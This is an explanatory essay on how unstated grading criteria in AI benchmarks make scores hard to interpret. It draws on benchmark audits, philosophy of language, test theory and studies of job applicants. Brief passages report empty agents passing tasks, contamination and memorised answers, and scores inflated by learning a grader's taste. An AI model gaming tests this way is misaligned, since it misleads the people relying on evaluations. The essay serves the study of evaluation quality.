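# Unstated criteria in AI benchmarks: do scores measure task knowledge or guesses about what the grader wants?

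## What an unstated criterion is, and four ways to read a score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that developers use to compare models. Many benchmarks grade models partly on unstated criteria, which are requirements that the grader (whatever decides between pass and fail) enforces but the instructions do not mention. An unstated criterion may be as small as the name of a file, or it may be a precaution that a professional would take unprompted. Such criteria make scores hard to interpret because a model that meets one may have understood the work or may have guessed what the grader checks for, and a pass does not show which.

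### The parts of a benchmark task

The simplest benchmarks resemble a school exam. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The model reads each problem and writes a number, a program compares that number with an answer key, and the score is the share of answers that match. Researchers then cite the score as evidence about "multi-step mathematical reasoning".

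Newer benchmarks often test agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent gets instructions in ordinary language, along with materials or a whole environment to work in, such as a folder of spreadsheets or a copy of an airline's booking system. Its answer is usually the state in which it leaves that environment. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may report that it has booked the flight, but it succeeds only if the database holds a reservation.

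The grader then scores the model's work. It may be software tests, an answer key, a human expert or another language model, and experts and models often work from a rubric, a list of separate criteria. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, the instructions are a problem report from an open-source Python project, the environment is the project's code, and the grader is a set of tests hidden from the model. The model passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and nothing else breaks. Most graders are based on a reference solution, an answer that a person wrote earlier and that the benchmark's makers used to derive the tests or the key. The pass rate is the share of tasks that the model solves, often averaged over several attempts because the same model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next.

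It is fair to hide a benchmark's tests, just as teachers keep exams secret beforehand, but hidden tests are different from hidden requirements. *Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, illustrates the difference with an example. If the public specification asks for a program that reads any valid file in JSON, a common data format, the tests may use a JSON file that the programmer has never seen. But if the specification asks for JSON and CSV, and the grader also requires YAML, a third format, then the grader is checking for something that nobody requested.

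### Three kinds of unstated criterion

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) use a small example to explain one category of benchmark fault in their large audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. The instruction is to "sort the records", but the test accepts only descending order by a secondary key, a further field that the instruction never names. If the records are customers, each with a name, a city and the date of the last order, one programmer might sort them by name from A to Z and another might put the most recent order first. Both would have followed the instruction, but at most one would pass.

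A task is underspecified when its instructions allow several reasonable solutions but the grader accepts only some of them. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification in nearly the same way, as the omission of essential requirements so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Fault lists for coding benchmarks also include this problem. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which describes the repair of one such benchmark, calls it an "unstated test requirement", meaning behaviour, names or files that the tests require but the instruction never states.

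Wang and colleagues gave their auditing program the rule that everything a model needs in order to pass must be in the prompt (the written instructions), the files that come with the task, or the standard knowledge of the field. Unstated criteria should not all be treated alike, and this rule suggests sorting them by where a solver could find them, if anywhere.

Some unstated criteria are arbitrary, and competence at the task would not reveal them. Suppose a task asks for a program that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the hidden test calls a function named "to_celsius_v2". A correct converter with any other name fails. Anthropic's guide reports a similar real case from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where a task may ask for a script without naming a file path while the tests check for it at one specific path.

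Other criteria can be found in the task materials. Suppose a task asks for the May sales report, and the grader looks for a file called "2026-05-sales". The instructions give no file name, but the folder already holds "2026-01-sales" through "2026-04-sales". A solver who checks the folder before starting will get the name right.

The remaining criteria come from common sense or professional training. For example, a task asks for a script that deletes inactive accounts from a company's live customer database, and the grader fails every script that does not make a backup first. Neither the instructions nor the files mention backups, but an experienced database administrator would usually make one.

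Criteria of these last two sorts are inferable, meaning that a competent person could work them out from the task, its materials or common knowledge. The line between inferable and arbitrary criteria is not sharp. To locate it, Wang and colleagues propose imagining five competent developers in the field who are given the instructions but not the tests. If most of them would produce solutions that the tests reject, the task is at fault. On their severity scale, a vague instruction is not a fault if the expected approach is standard in the field. A gap is minor if bridging it takes deliberate work, such as searching a project's history, even though some competent people will settle on a different reasonable interpretation and fail. A gap is major only if expertise cannot close it.

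The instructions alone are often not enough to classify a criterion. A function name that looks arbitrary in the instructions may follow a pattern used throughout the project. For this reason, when OpenAI audited a coding benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it gave its reviewing agents access to each project's code so that they could distinguish ambiguity that nearby code resolves from what OpenAI calls "true underspecification".

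People who build benchmarks disagree about how much a task may leave unsaid. Anthropic holds that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description, while Wang and colleagues allow a task to leave out what standard domain knowledge covers. Anthropic's stricter rule protects a model from unfair failure, but it also limits what a task can test. If the instructions for the database task included "make a backup first", the task would test whether the model follows an instruction, not whether it makes a backup without being told.

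### Four readings of one score

Social scientists use the term "construct" for a quantity that researchers can measure only through indicators such as test scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs such as reasoning ability and programming skill with height, which can be measured with a ruler. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. It can be low even when every grade is accurate by the grader's own rules. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 21.1% required answers in a structured format that can itself be difficult for models, so a low score on those benchmarks may reflect trouble with the format. They recommend testing such side skills separately. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of their benchmark's construct validity.

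*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for agent benchmarks. A model should be able to solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should report success if and only if the model solved the task. A failure of either condition produces two kinds of error: false negatives, where the grader rejects a correct solution such as the alphabetical list of customers, and false positives, where a model passes without having the ability.

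A prior is what a model tends to assume before it uses the details of the task, and it comes mostly from training. People have priors too. A British pedestrian looks right before stepping off the kerb, a habit that is sound in Britain but dangerous in France. When she does this at home, an observer can't tell whether she thought about which country she was in.

If a model's script for the database task makes the backup, the grader records the same result whatever the reason for it. The model may have made the backup because it recognised that the deletion is irreversible and that somebody may later want an account back, which is a pass from understanding. It may instead add a backup to every script that touches a database, which is a pass from a prior. Or its training data may have included this task and its solution, a problem that researchers call contamination, in which case the pass comes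 from memory.

Suppose instead that the script makes no backup. This may be a failure from ignorance that the command permanently destroys the data, which is how most readers of a benchmark table will interpret any failure. But the script may rest on the assumption that the customers had asked the company to erase their data, in which case a fresh copy would defeat the purpose, or that a company with a live customer database already runs nightly backups. Either would be a failure from another reasonable reading of the task, and a human expert could fail in the same way.

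The possible readings of a score depend on the kind of criterion. If the criterion is arbitrary, understanding cannot explain a pass, since there was nothing to understand. A model that produces the name "to_celsius_v2" got lucky, had a prior that happened to favor that name, or had memorized the answer. Ignorance of the field cannot explain a failure to produce that name either. If the criterion is inferable, all four readings remain possible, which makes the score hard to interpret.

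A prior differs from knowledge when circumstances change. If customers have demanded that their data be erased, for instance, a model with only the habit of making backups will make one anyway. Much professional skill does consist of good habits, and a database administrator who always makes backups is no worse for doing it without reflection. But a benchmark on which the usual precaution is always correct cannot distinguish the habit from understanding.

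Some evidence suggests that models fill gaps in prompts by default, and that their defaults are unsteady. Yang and colleagues left plausible requirements out of prompts for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. In 41.1% of cases, models from 2024 and early 2025 satisfied a missing requirement more than 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, and the researchers suspect that developers had trained such widely shared preferences into the models. It fell to 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather. The defaults also shifted between versions of the same model. After one update, OpenAI's GPT-4o was 48% less likely on average to produce skimmable text when the prompt did not ask for it. The update probably changed the model's habits rather than its ability to write skimmable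 text, but a benchmark with an unstated criterion about layout would have recorded the change as a decline in skill.

An agent can also pass tasks without any ability. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and its airline section includes requests the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than a GPT-4o agent did. The empty agent had not looked up any ticket rules, but on the requests it should have refused, the grader could not distinguish doing nothing from a correct refusal.

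Some failures are weak evidence about a model's ability, and a guide from Anthropic describes two cases. Its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing the results of scientific papers. A researcher then found several faults, including ambiguous instructions and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs the score was 95%. Unfair grading may not explain the whole 53-point rise, because Anthropic also moved the model to a less restrictive scaffold, the software through which a model uses its tools. In the second case, METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found that the instructions for some of its tasks gave a target score but the grading required a higher one. Models that aimed for the stated target therefore lost points and did worse than models that ignored it.

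### Decisions that rest on scores

This matters more because companies use capability scores to decide what they may release, not only to advertise. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development.

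OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that internal evaluations of Astra, a model not yet released, showed such an advance in coding and cybersecurity that the company could no longer rule out Critical capability. Under this policy, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra in August 2026 where that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. After further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model was the first to meet the threshold. It based this conclusion on expert assessments as well as scores.

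The European Union's AI Act also provides for the use of benchmarks. Under *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a general-purpose model can be classified as having "systemic risk" because of its capabilities, which can be evaluated by means that include "indicators and benchmarks".

Unstated criteria can make a score too low or too high, and the direction matters. If a test of hacking ability accepts an attack program only under a file name that the instructions omit, a capable model fails and looks less dangerous than it is. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are developers' arguments that a model is safe enough. A test of careful conduct can instead score a model too high. A model that habitually makes backups, even of data it should have erased, passes the database task and looks more prudent than it is.

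## Theory: why tasks leave criteria out, and what that does to a score

No benchmark task can state all of its criteria, because every instruction relies on the reader to fill in what the writer left out. Philosophers and AI researchers explained why decades before language models existed. A benchmark designer can only choose which criteria to leave unstated, and that choice changes what the score measures.

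### Why no instruction is complete

The philosopher Paul Grice tried to explain how people understand more than a speaker says. In one of his examples, a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The driver takes this to mean that the garage is open and sells petrol, though the passer-by said neither.

Grice's explanation starts from his Cooperative Principle, which 1000-Word Philosophy's *Gricean Conversational Implicature* (2022) paraphrases as a duty to be helpful with the right information at the right time. The principle covers more specific rules, called maxims, including two about quantity. According to the course handout *Grice's System*, these are that speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. The driver can therefore reason that a closed garage would be useless to him and that he has no reason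 to think the passer-by is unhelpful, so the passer-by must believe the garage is open.

Grice's rule against saying too much explains why good instructions are short. A manager who asks an administrator to delete inactive accounts does not add that the active ones should be kept. If he did, the administrator might wonder why he mentioned it. Listeners also draw conclusions from what is left out. If a manager asks for a function without giving a name, the programmer can fairly conclude that any sensible name will do, because a manager who needed "to_celsius_v2" would have said so. A hidden test for that name fails the programmer for reasoning the way Grice thought listeners do.

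This kind of reasoning works only if the speaker knows what the hearer needs and wants to supply it. Benchmark tasks often don't meet that condition. In SWE-bench Verified, users of Python projects wrote the problem reports for maintainers who knew the code. The tests came later, with the fix, so the users could hardly have mentioned what the tests would require.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, tried to get programs to fill such gaps and found that they are endless. He called this the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980). For example, a rowboat can carry people across a river only if the oars and rowlocks are there, are unbroken and fit each other. A writer can add conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another. Everyday questions have the same gaps. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash does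 not mention that the car has to get there.

McCarthy's main example is an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When the puzzler rules out bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When he hears the proper solution, he objects that the boat might leak. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it. People solve the puzzle without that help, so a program with common sense should too. A benchmark designer who leaves the backup out of the database task follows the same reasoning.

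His remedy, circumscription, lets a program assume that the only relevant things are those the known facts require. If the facts mention blocks A, B and C, the program concludes that there are no others, because that is the smallest set the facts allow. The same step rules out the bridge, and it also rules out the leak if the facts include the rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. These conclusions are provisional. In ordinary logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion, but a program using circumscription must withdraw its conclusion if a fourth block or a bridge is added to the facts.

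Such assumptions resemble a model's priors, since the reasoner makes them before considering any alternative. How firmly to hold them depends on the setting. McCarthy thought that someone solving a puzzle can treat it as settled that there is no bridge, but that someone beside a real river should treat this only as a hypothesis. He had argued similarly in a 1972 draft, *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem*, that someone advising real travellers would want to know whether there was a bridge, while someone reading a puzzle would dismiss the question as against the spirit of the thing.

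Benchmarks mix the two settings. The prompt for the database task describes a company with live customers, as in a real job, but the grader marks the script as if the task were a puzzle with one accepted solution. A model that would ask a real employer about backups usually can't ask anyone in a benchmark, so it has to guess which convention the grader uses, however much it knows about databases.

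The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, concerns what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two actions, painting an object and moving it. Suppose a program's only rules are that painting changes an object's colour and moving changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue and then carries it into the garden, the program cannot prove that the object is still blue, because its rules don't exclude the possibility that moving changes colour. Excluding such possibilities takes a separate statement for nearly every pair of an action and a property. With 20 actions and 50 properties, that makes almost 1,000 statements, nearly all of them too obvious for a person to mention.

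Researchers have more or less solved this logical version with a default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence of change. Philosophers still dispute a wider version, about how anyone picks out what is relevant. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard should attend to the cup if it is making tea, but to the bare shelf if it is cleaning the cupboard. Language models do not reason from a database of logical sentences, so the problem may not arise inside them in this form, but it does arise for people who write tasks. An instruction to fix one bug does not mention the thousands of things that the fix must not disturb. SWE-bench Verified enforces many of them anyway, by requiring that tests that passed before the fix still pass after it, and few programmers would call that unfair.

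### Stating too much and stating too little

Since some omissions are unavoidable, designers need a way to judge how much harm each one does, and research on tests for people offers one. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, described two major threats to construct validity. The first, construct underrepresentation, arises when a test is too narrow and misses important parts of the ability. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, arises when a test is too broad, so that scores also depend on something other than the ability. Messick's examples of this second threat include people's tendencies to guess.

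Irrelevant variance can raise or lower a score. A history exam written in difficult prose gives poor readers lower scores than their knowledge of history deserves, an effect Messick called construct-irrelevant difficulty. Construct-irrelevant easiness occurs when a clue in the question gives the answer away, or when some people already know the material, such as a musician who has practised the piece used in a sight-reading test.

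Stating every criterion creates the first threat because the task then tests less of the skill. For example, a database task that asks for a backup no longer tests whether the model would think to make one. The second threat arises when a task states too little, such as the name a temperature converter must have. This adds irrelevant difficulty for a model that writes a correct converter but fails because of its name, and irrelevant easiness for a model that habitually uses the required name.

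A designer loses nothing by stating an arbitrary criterion, such as a function name or a file path, because guessing it is not part of the skill being tested. The two risks trade off only for criteria that can be inferred, since working out the requirement may be part of what the designer wants to measure.

People often disagree about whether a skill is part of what a test is meant to measure. Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious", and gave the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas. An examiner might well treat that skill as a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of what American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". The backup is a similar case. It is a distraction if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can write correct database commands, but central if a company wants to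 know whether it can leave the model alone with its customer records. Messick held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself, so the same benchmark could support one of these conclusions but not the other.

Benchmark designers therefore need to define what they are measuring, and many do not do this clearly. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks and found that 78.2% of the articles gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about four in ten had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, which suggests that underrepresentation is common too.

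Bean and colleagues advise designers to "measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". If a benchmark requires knowledge it isn't meant to measure, they recommend testing that knowledge directly and adjusting the scores. For the database task, a designer might separately ask the model what an administrator should do before an irreversible deletion. If the model recommends a backup but its script doesn't make one, ignorance of the precaution is no longer a good explanation for the failure. Bean and colleagues also recommend studying failures to see whether they are related to the ability the benchmark is meant to measure or to something else.

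### How a weaker solver can score higher

A little arithmetic shows what an unstated criterion can do to a comparison between models. Take a task with a single unstated criterion. Let q be the chance that a solver adopts the grader's criterion, e the chance that it succeeds once it has adopted it, and r the chance that it passes without adopting it. Then:

pass rate = q·e + (1 − q)·r

The first term covers the attempts in which the solver works toward what the grader will check, and the second covers the rest. In the "sort the records" example, q is the chance that a programmer chooses the order the test expects, and e is the chance that the sorting code then works. If the test is strict, r is zero. It is above zero if, for example, some of the test files contain only one record, so that every order is correct.

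Suppose r is zero and two programmers take the test. The skilled one writes working code 90% of the time but picks the expected order only 40% of the time, perhaps because she follows the usual convention of sorting in ascending order. The weaker one writes working code half the time, but he has practised on exercises by the same test-maker and picks the expected order 80% of the time.

| Solver | q | e | Pass rate with the criterion unstated | Pass rate with the criterion stated |
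|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Weaker | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The weaker programmer scores higher, 0.40 to 0.36. If the instructions named the order, q would be 1 for both and the skilled programmer would win by a wide margin. A small increase in r also removes the reversal. If r is the same for both, they tie at 0.42 when it reaches 0.1, and the skilled programmer leads above that. A hidden criterion therefore distorts rankings most when the grader is strict about it.

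The formula also shows how a score can rise without any gain in skill. If the skilled programmer learns the test-maker's taste and her q rises from 0.4 to 0.8, her pass rate doubles to 0.72, although her code works no more often than before. A model developer who trains on benchmark-style tasks could get the same result and might report it as progress in programming.

q and e can't be recovered from a single pass rate. A score of 0.36 fits the skilled programmer, but it also fits someone who nearly always chooses the right order (q = 0.9) and usually fails to get the code to work (e = 0.4). More attempts would give a more precise estimate of the product but would not separate q from e. Researchers can separate them by stating the criterion, which sets q to 1, and running the test again, as several experiments have done. This assumes that the added sentence changes only q. If it also hints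 at how to do the task, e rises as well.

Real tasks often have more than one unstated criterion. A solver with a 90% chance of adopting each of five independent criteria has only a 59% chance of adopting all five, so a good solver can fail a task with many unstated criteria even if each one is sensible.

The do-nothing agent on τ-bench is the opposite extreme. It adopted no criterion, so its q was zero and its 38% pass rate on the airline tasks came entirely from r. Any other agent's score on those tasks includes some passes of the same kind, unless the designers remove them.

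A high q can still reflect expertise when the criterion is inferable. An experienced administrator adopts the backup criterion almost every time because she has seen what happens without a backup, and an employer would want a test to count that. But q reflects only luck, habit or memory if the criterion is arbitrary. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases, so someone has to examine the criterion before deciding whether differences in q belong in the score.

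### Priors and the ARC tests

If the prompt settles the criterion, q should be close to 1 for any careful reader; otherwise, q depends on the solver's prior. Giving examples instead of rules does not remove this dependence, because a finite set of examples is always consistent with more than one rule.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented colour word, "grue". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thing is grue if it is green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". People choose the first because they already have the right set of concepts.

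The sales reports work the same way. Four files named "2026-01-sales" through "2026-04-sales" fit the rule that the company names each report by year and month, but they also fit the rule that it did so until April and then changed its system. Almost everyone would name the next file "2026-05-sales", and they would be right to, but the four files don't prove that the pattern continues. So even an inferable criterion depends on a prior. It is inferable because competent people share that prior and have good reason to.

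François Chollet starts from a similar idea in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and priors into skill at tasks it has not seen before. By this definition, a high score alone is little evidence of intelligence, because the solver may have learned quickly, started with assumptions that suited the test, or practised a great deal on similar tasks. A measure of intelligence has to account for priors, experience and how far the new task differs from the old ones.

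Chollet's own test, ARC, consists of small puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The solver is never told the rule, so every task has an unstated criterion. Chollet answered the charge of unfairness by making each puzzle new and relying only on an explicit set of priors that all test-takers share. He took these from what psychologists call Core Knowledge, basic notions of objects, counting and geometry that he regarded as innate in people.

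ARC was hard for AI for several years, but it no longer is. In the 2025 competition on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the best of 1,455 teams scored 24% on the private test set (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). In the results of 4 December 2026, four teams passed 85%, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, leaves out more. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. People could solve all of them. The Decoder reported that no leading model reached 1% when the foundation released the test in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares its play with that of about 500 members of the public and reports that, on 96%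 of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100%.

These scores depend on the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The 99.9% came with an adapter that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. As in Messick's question, which score is the better measure depends on whether choosing what to write down is part of intelligence, which would favor the lower score, or a side skill, which would favor the higher one. ARC Prize now publishes both.

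The ARC results are good evidence that current systems can discover a criterion that nobody has told them, but ARC-AGI-3, unlike many benchmarks, lets a player do so by trying a move and watching what happens. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard this way. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of moves, then record which guesses they have confirmed and which they have ruled out. This exploration raises q during the task. A model gets no such feedback when it has to guess the name of a function in a hidden test or decide whether to make a backup.

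Restricting ARC to priors that everybody shares also limits what it can test. The restriction excludes professional conventions, which vary by trade and are learned through training. Chollet could hardly have included the database backup, because a solver who had never worked with databases would have had no fair chance of thinking of it. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. A benchmark of professional work cannot equalise priors in this way, because some of them are part of the expertise it is meant to test.

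### Should designers state every requirement?

Zhu and colleagues define task validity as the condition that a task can be solved if and only if the solver has the target ability. Shortcuts and impossible tasks both violate it. They checked ten popular agent benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven. Daniel Kang's summary of the work, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, gives an example from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. The grader looked for an element that a website had since removed, so it marked correct actions as wrong.

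They argue for stating requirements mainly on grounds of fairness and accuracy. They want designers to specify the answer format in the task description, and cite earlier work in which implicit assumptions about format led researchers to underestimate performance by 5.3%. Once the instructions state the format, they count not following it as a true failure.

They also advise designers to build an automatic solver that proves each task can be done. The solver catches broken environments but can miss unstated criteria. If the designers base it on the reference solution, it already uses the hidden function name and will pass a task that no outsider could. Their advice to look for easy tasks that agents consistently fail is more useful for finding unstated criteria.

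Jonathan Gabor, in *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, argues that this kind of fairness has a drawback. He asked GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to write a minimal clone of git, the program developers use to track versions of their code. The clone passed a set of simple tests, but Gabor found four problems when he inspected it. Two violated explicit instructions, and he could address those by adding tests. One was a design choice he thought defensible. The last was that the program let a user commit and modify files outside the repository, the folder it is supposed to manage.

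Gabor considered this a serious flaw, but the instructions had not mentioned it. He wrote that, as an auditor, he would judge a test for it too strict. He could make the test fair by adding the rule to the instructions, but a designer who does this for every side effect and edge case ends up measuring only how well a model follows and implements instructions. A model meant to replace a developer would have to think of such details itself. Gabor therefore encourages designers to leave out some requirements, especially those obvious to a human developer, and see which assumptions models fail to make.

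Gabor then tried a newer model, GPT-5.2-codex, at a high reasoning setting. It did better on average, but in 75% of its runs the program still allowed writes outside the repository. He ran it only "a couple times", so the percentage is rough. Both models are also well behind those of late 2026, so the trial is more useful as an illustration of his argument than as a measure of what models can do now.

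One reader of the post doubted that the flaw shows ignorance. The reader argued that a reasonable developer might agree that the program should eventually block such writes but still leave the safeguard out of a first version, particularly without knowing what the clone was for. The reader was willing to bet that success would rise a lot if the prompt described the code as production software for a large company. Gabor did not test this, but if the reader is right, the model had the relevant knowledge and left the safeguard out because the prompt said "minimal", so the 75% reflects a low q rather than a lack of skill.

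Gabor also understates what a fully specified task can measure. A mathematical theorem is stated completely, yet proving it may still take great ability. Complete instructions remove the need to discover the requirements, but they don't make it any easier to raise e, the chance of meeting them. His point is strongest for work such as software development, where much of the skill lies in knowing what the customer forgot to ask for.

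The two positions differ mainly over what a coding benchmark should measure. The rule that Zhu and colleagues propose depends on the target ability, which it leaves the designer to choose. If that ability is "implement a written specification", the repository test makes the task invalid, because a solver can have the ability and fail. If it is "write a version-control program that a careful team would accept", the same test may be necessary, because a solver who ignores the danger lacks part of the ability. Evidence about models cannot settle which ability to measure, but evidence about people can narrow the disagreement. If most competent developers given Gabor's instructions would block such writes without being told, the broader definition is reasonable. If they would split, as his reader suspects, the test is unfair under either definition.

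A commenter on Gabor's post proposed a compromise that would let the model ask questions about the task. The designers would write short instructions for the model and detailed ones for a second model acting as its manager. The manager would answer a question only if the detailed instructions covered it. The score could also reflect how many questions the first model needed to ask.

This would put the model closer to the position of the man on McCarthy's riverbank, who can ask about the bridge. It would also make arbitrary criteria fair, since a model could ask what to call the function. The commenter worried that the manager might reveal too much and noted that it is hard to decide what counts as one question. Another problem with scoring by the number of questions is that a developer who has never thought about writes outside the repository would not ask about them, and neither would one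 who blocks them as a matter of course. The designers would still have to test the finished program to tell the two apart.

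## Evidence from tests of people

Tests of people can have unstated criteria too. Psychologists can check what these tests measure in a way that benchmark designers rarely can, for example by comparing job applicants' scores with supervisors' later ratings of their work. Some of this research suggests that skill at guessing what a test rewards is useful outside the test. In other studies, people passed by using rules of thumb, or failed because they answered a different question from the one the tester had in mind.

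### Job applicants who guess the criteria

Many companies select staff with assessment centres, which are sessions of simulated work such as group discussions and presentations. Assessors rate candidates on qualities such as persuasiveness and organisation, often without telling them which qualities count. Candidates can infer many of these criteria. For example, someone who has to sell a product can guess that the assessors are rating persuasiveness.

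Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues (2011), in *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work*, reviewed research on how well candidates can tell what assessors are rating, which they call the "ability to identify criteria". After each exercise, researchers ask the candidates to write down what they think the assessors rated. Trained raters then score how closely the answers match the actual criteria, from 0 (no match) to 3 (complete match). This score comes close to measuring q, the chance that a solver adopts the grader's criterion, directly.

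Candidates who were better at identifying the criteria also scored higher, with correlations between .23 and .49 in eight studies of assessment centres, interviews and personality questionnaires. General intelligence doesn't fully explain this, because in more than one study the ability to identify criteria still predicted scores after researchers controlled for intelligence. In another study, candidates got better ratings on the qualities they had identified than on the ones they had missed. Differences in intelligence between candidates can't explain that result, because it compares each candidate's ratings with their own ratings on other qualities. However, people may also find it easier to notice the qualities they are good at.

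The ability to identify criteria also predicted how people did at work, although it looks like a source of construct-irrelevant variance in the assessment, since a rating of persuasiveness shouldn't depend on guessing that persuasiveness is on the list. In one study in the review, supervisors' ratings of job performance correlated .27 with this ability and .21 with the assessment centre score. When the researchers controlled for the ability to identify criteria, the assessment centre score no longer predicted job performance significantly. Kleinmann and colleagues suggest that this is because managers' jobs rarely come with an explicit list of demands. Someone who can work out what assessors want may also be able to work out what a boss wants.

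The effect is modest, as a correlation of .27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in supervisors' ratings. Supervisors are also graders with unstated criteria, so an employee who reads the boss well might get a good rating without doing better work. A study that relies on ratings can't rule this out. Researchers would need a measure such as sales or error rates to tell whether these candidates were better at the job or better at pleasing the people judging them.

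### What happens when assessors reveal the criteria

If these tests predict job performance partly because people have to guess the criteria, they should predict it less well when assessors tell everyone the criteria. Kleinmann and colleagues describe two studies that found this pattern. In one, an assessment centre predicted scores in a second centre much better when the first kept its criteria hidden. In the other, a flight simulation with hidden criteria was better at predicting how directive people would say they were in the cockpit a year later. A study of interviews found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

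None of these studies used supervisors' ratings, so Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues ran one that did, reported in *Transparency of Assessment Centers*. Over one day, 194 employed people who would soon apply for new jobs took part in two group discussions and gave two presentations. One group was told nothing about the five qualities that the assessors would rate. The other got a list before each exercise, with examples of the behaviour that would count. The participants' supervisors rated their performance at work without knowing the assessment results.

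| What the test had to predict | Correlation with criteria hidden | Correlation with criteria revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Score in a second assessment centre | .62 | .34 |
| Self-reported directiveness in the cockpit a year later | .43 | −.02 |
| Supervisors' ratings of job performance (Ingold and colleagues) | .24 | .08 |

The result with supervisors' ratings is weaker evidence than it looks in the table. Participants joined groups according to when they were available, not at random, although the groups were similar in age, intelligence and job ratings. The researchers tested the difference by comparing the two groups' correlations for each of the five qualities, and got a p-value of .045. But the five correlations in each group come from the same people, so they are not independent. With roughly 90 people in each group, the difference between .24 and .08 is far from statistically significant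 when tested directly. The case for hidden criteria depends more on the agreement between several studies than on this one.

People who had seen the list of criteria did not score higher on average, although they did know more about what was being rated. When asked afterwards which of 11 qualities the assessors had and had not rated, they got about nine right, compared with fewer than seven in the other group. Ingold and colleagues suggest that knowing the criteria helps some people and makes others anxious. Knowing that persuasiveness counts may also not be enough to make someone persuasive. Many unstated criteria in benchmarks, such as a function name, are easy to meet once a solver knows about them, so stating them should raise scores more than it did here.

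Knowing the criteria seemed to change how self-promotion related to ratings at work. When the criteria were hidden, people who reported promoting themselves more during the exercises also tended to get better ratings at work (a correlation of .24). When the criteria were known, the relationship was slightly negative (−.20). This difference was significant (p = .003). Ingold and colleagues think people who knew the criteria tailored their self-promotion to them and so behaved less as they usually would at work.

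Revealing the criteria also had an advantage in some studies, where it made the ratings better measures of the particular qualities assessors wanted to rate. The British Psychological Society's summary of the 2011 review describes this as a trade-off between measuring each quality accurately and predicting overall job performance. A benchmark designer deciding whether to mention the backup in the database task may face the same trade-off.

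### Answering without reading the situation

A situational judgment test is a cheaper way to simulate a job. The candidate reads a description of a situation at work and chooses the best response from a list. To check whether the best response depends on the situation, Krumm, Lievens and colleagues, in *How “Situational” Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?*, deleted the situations and left only the possible responses.

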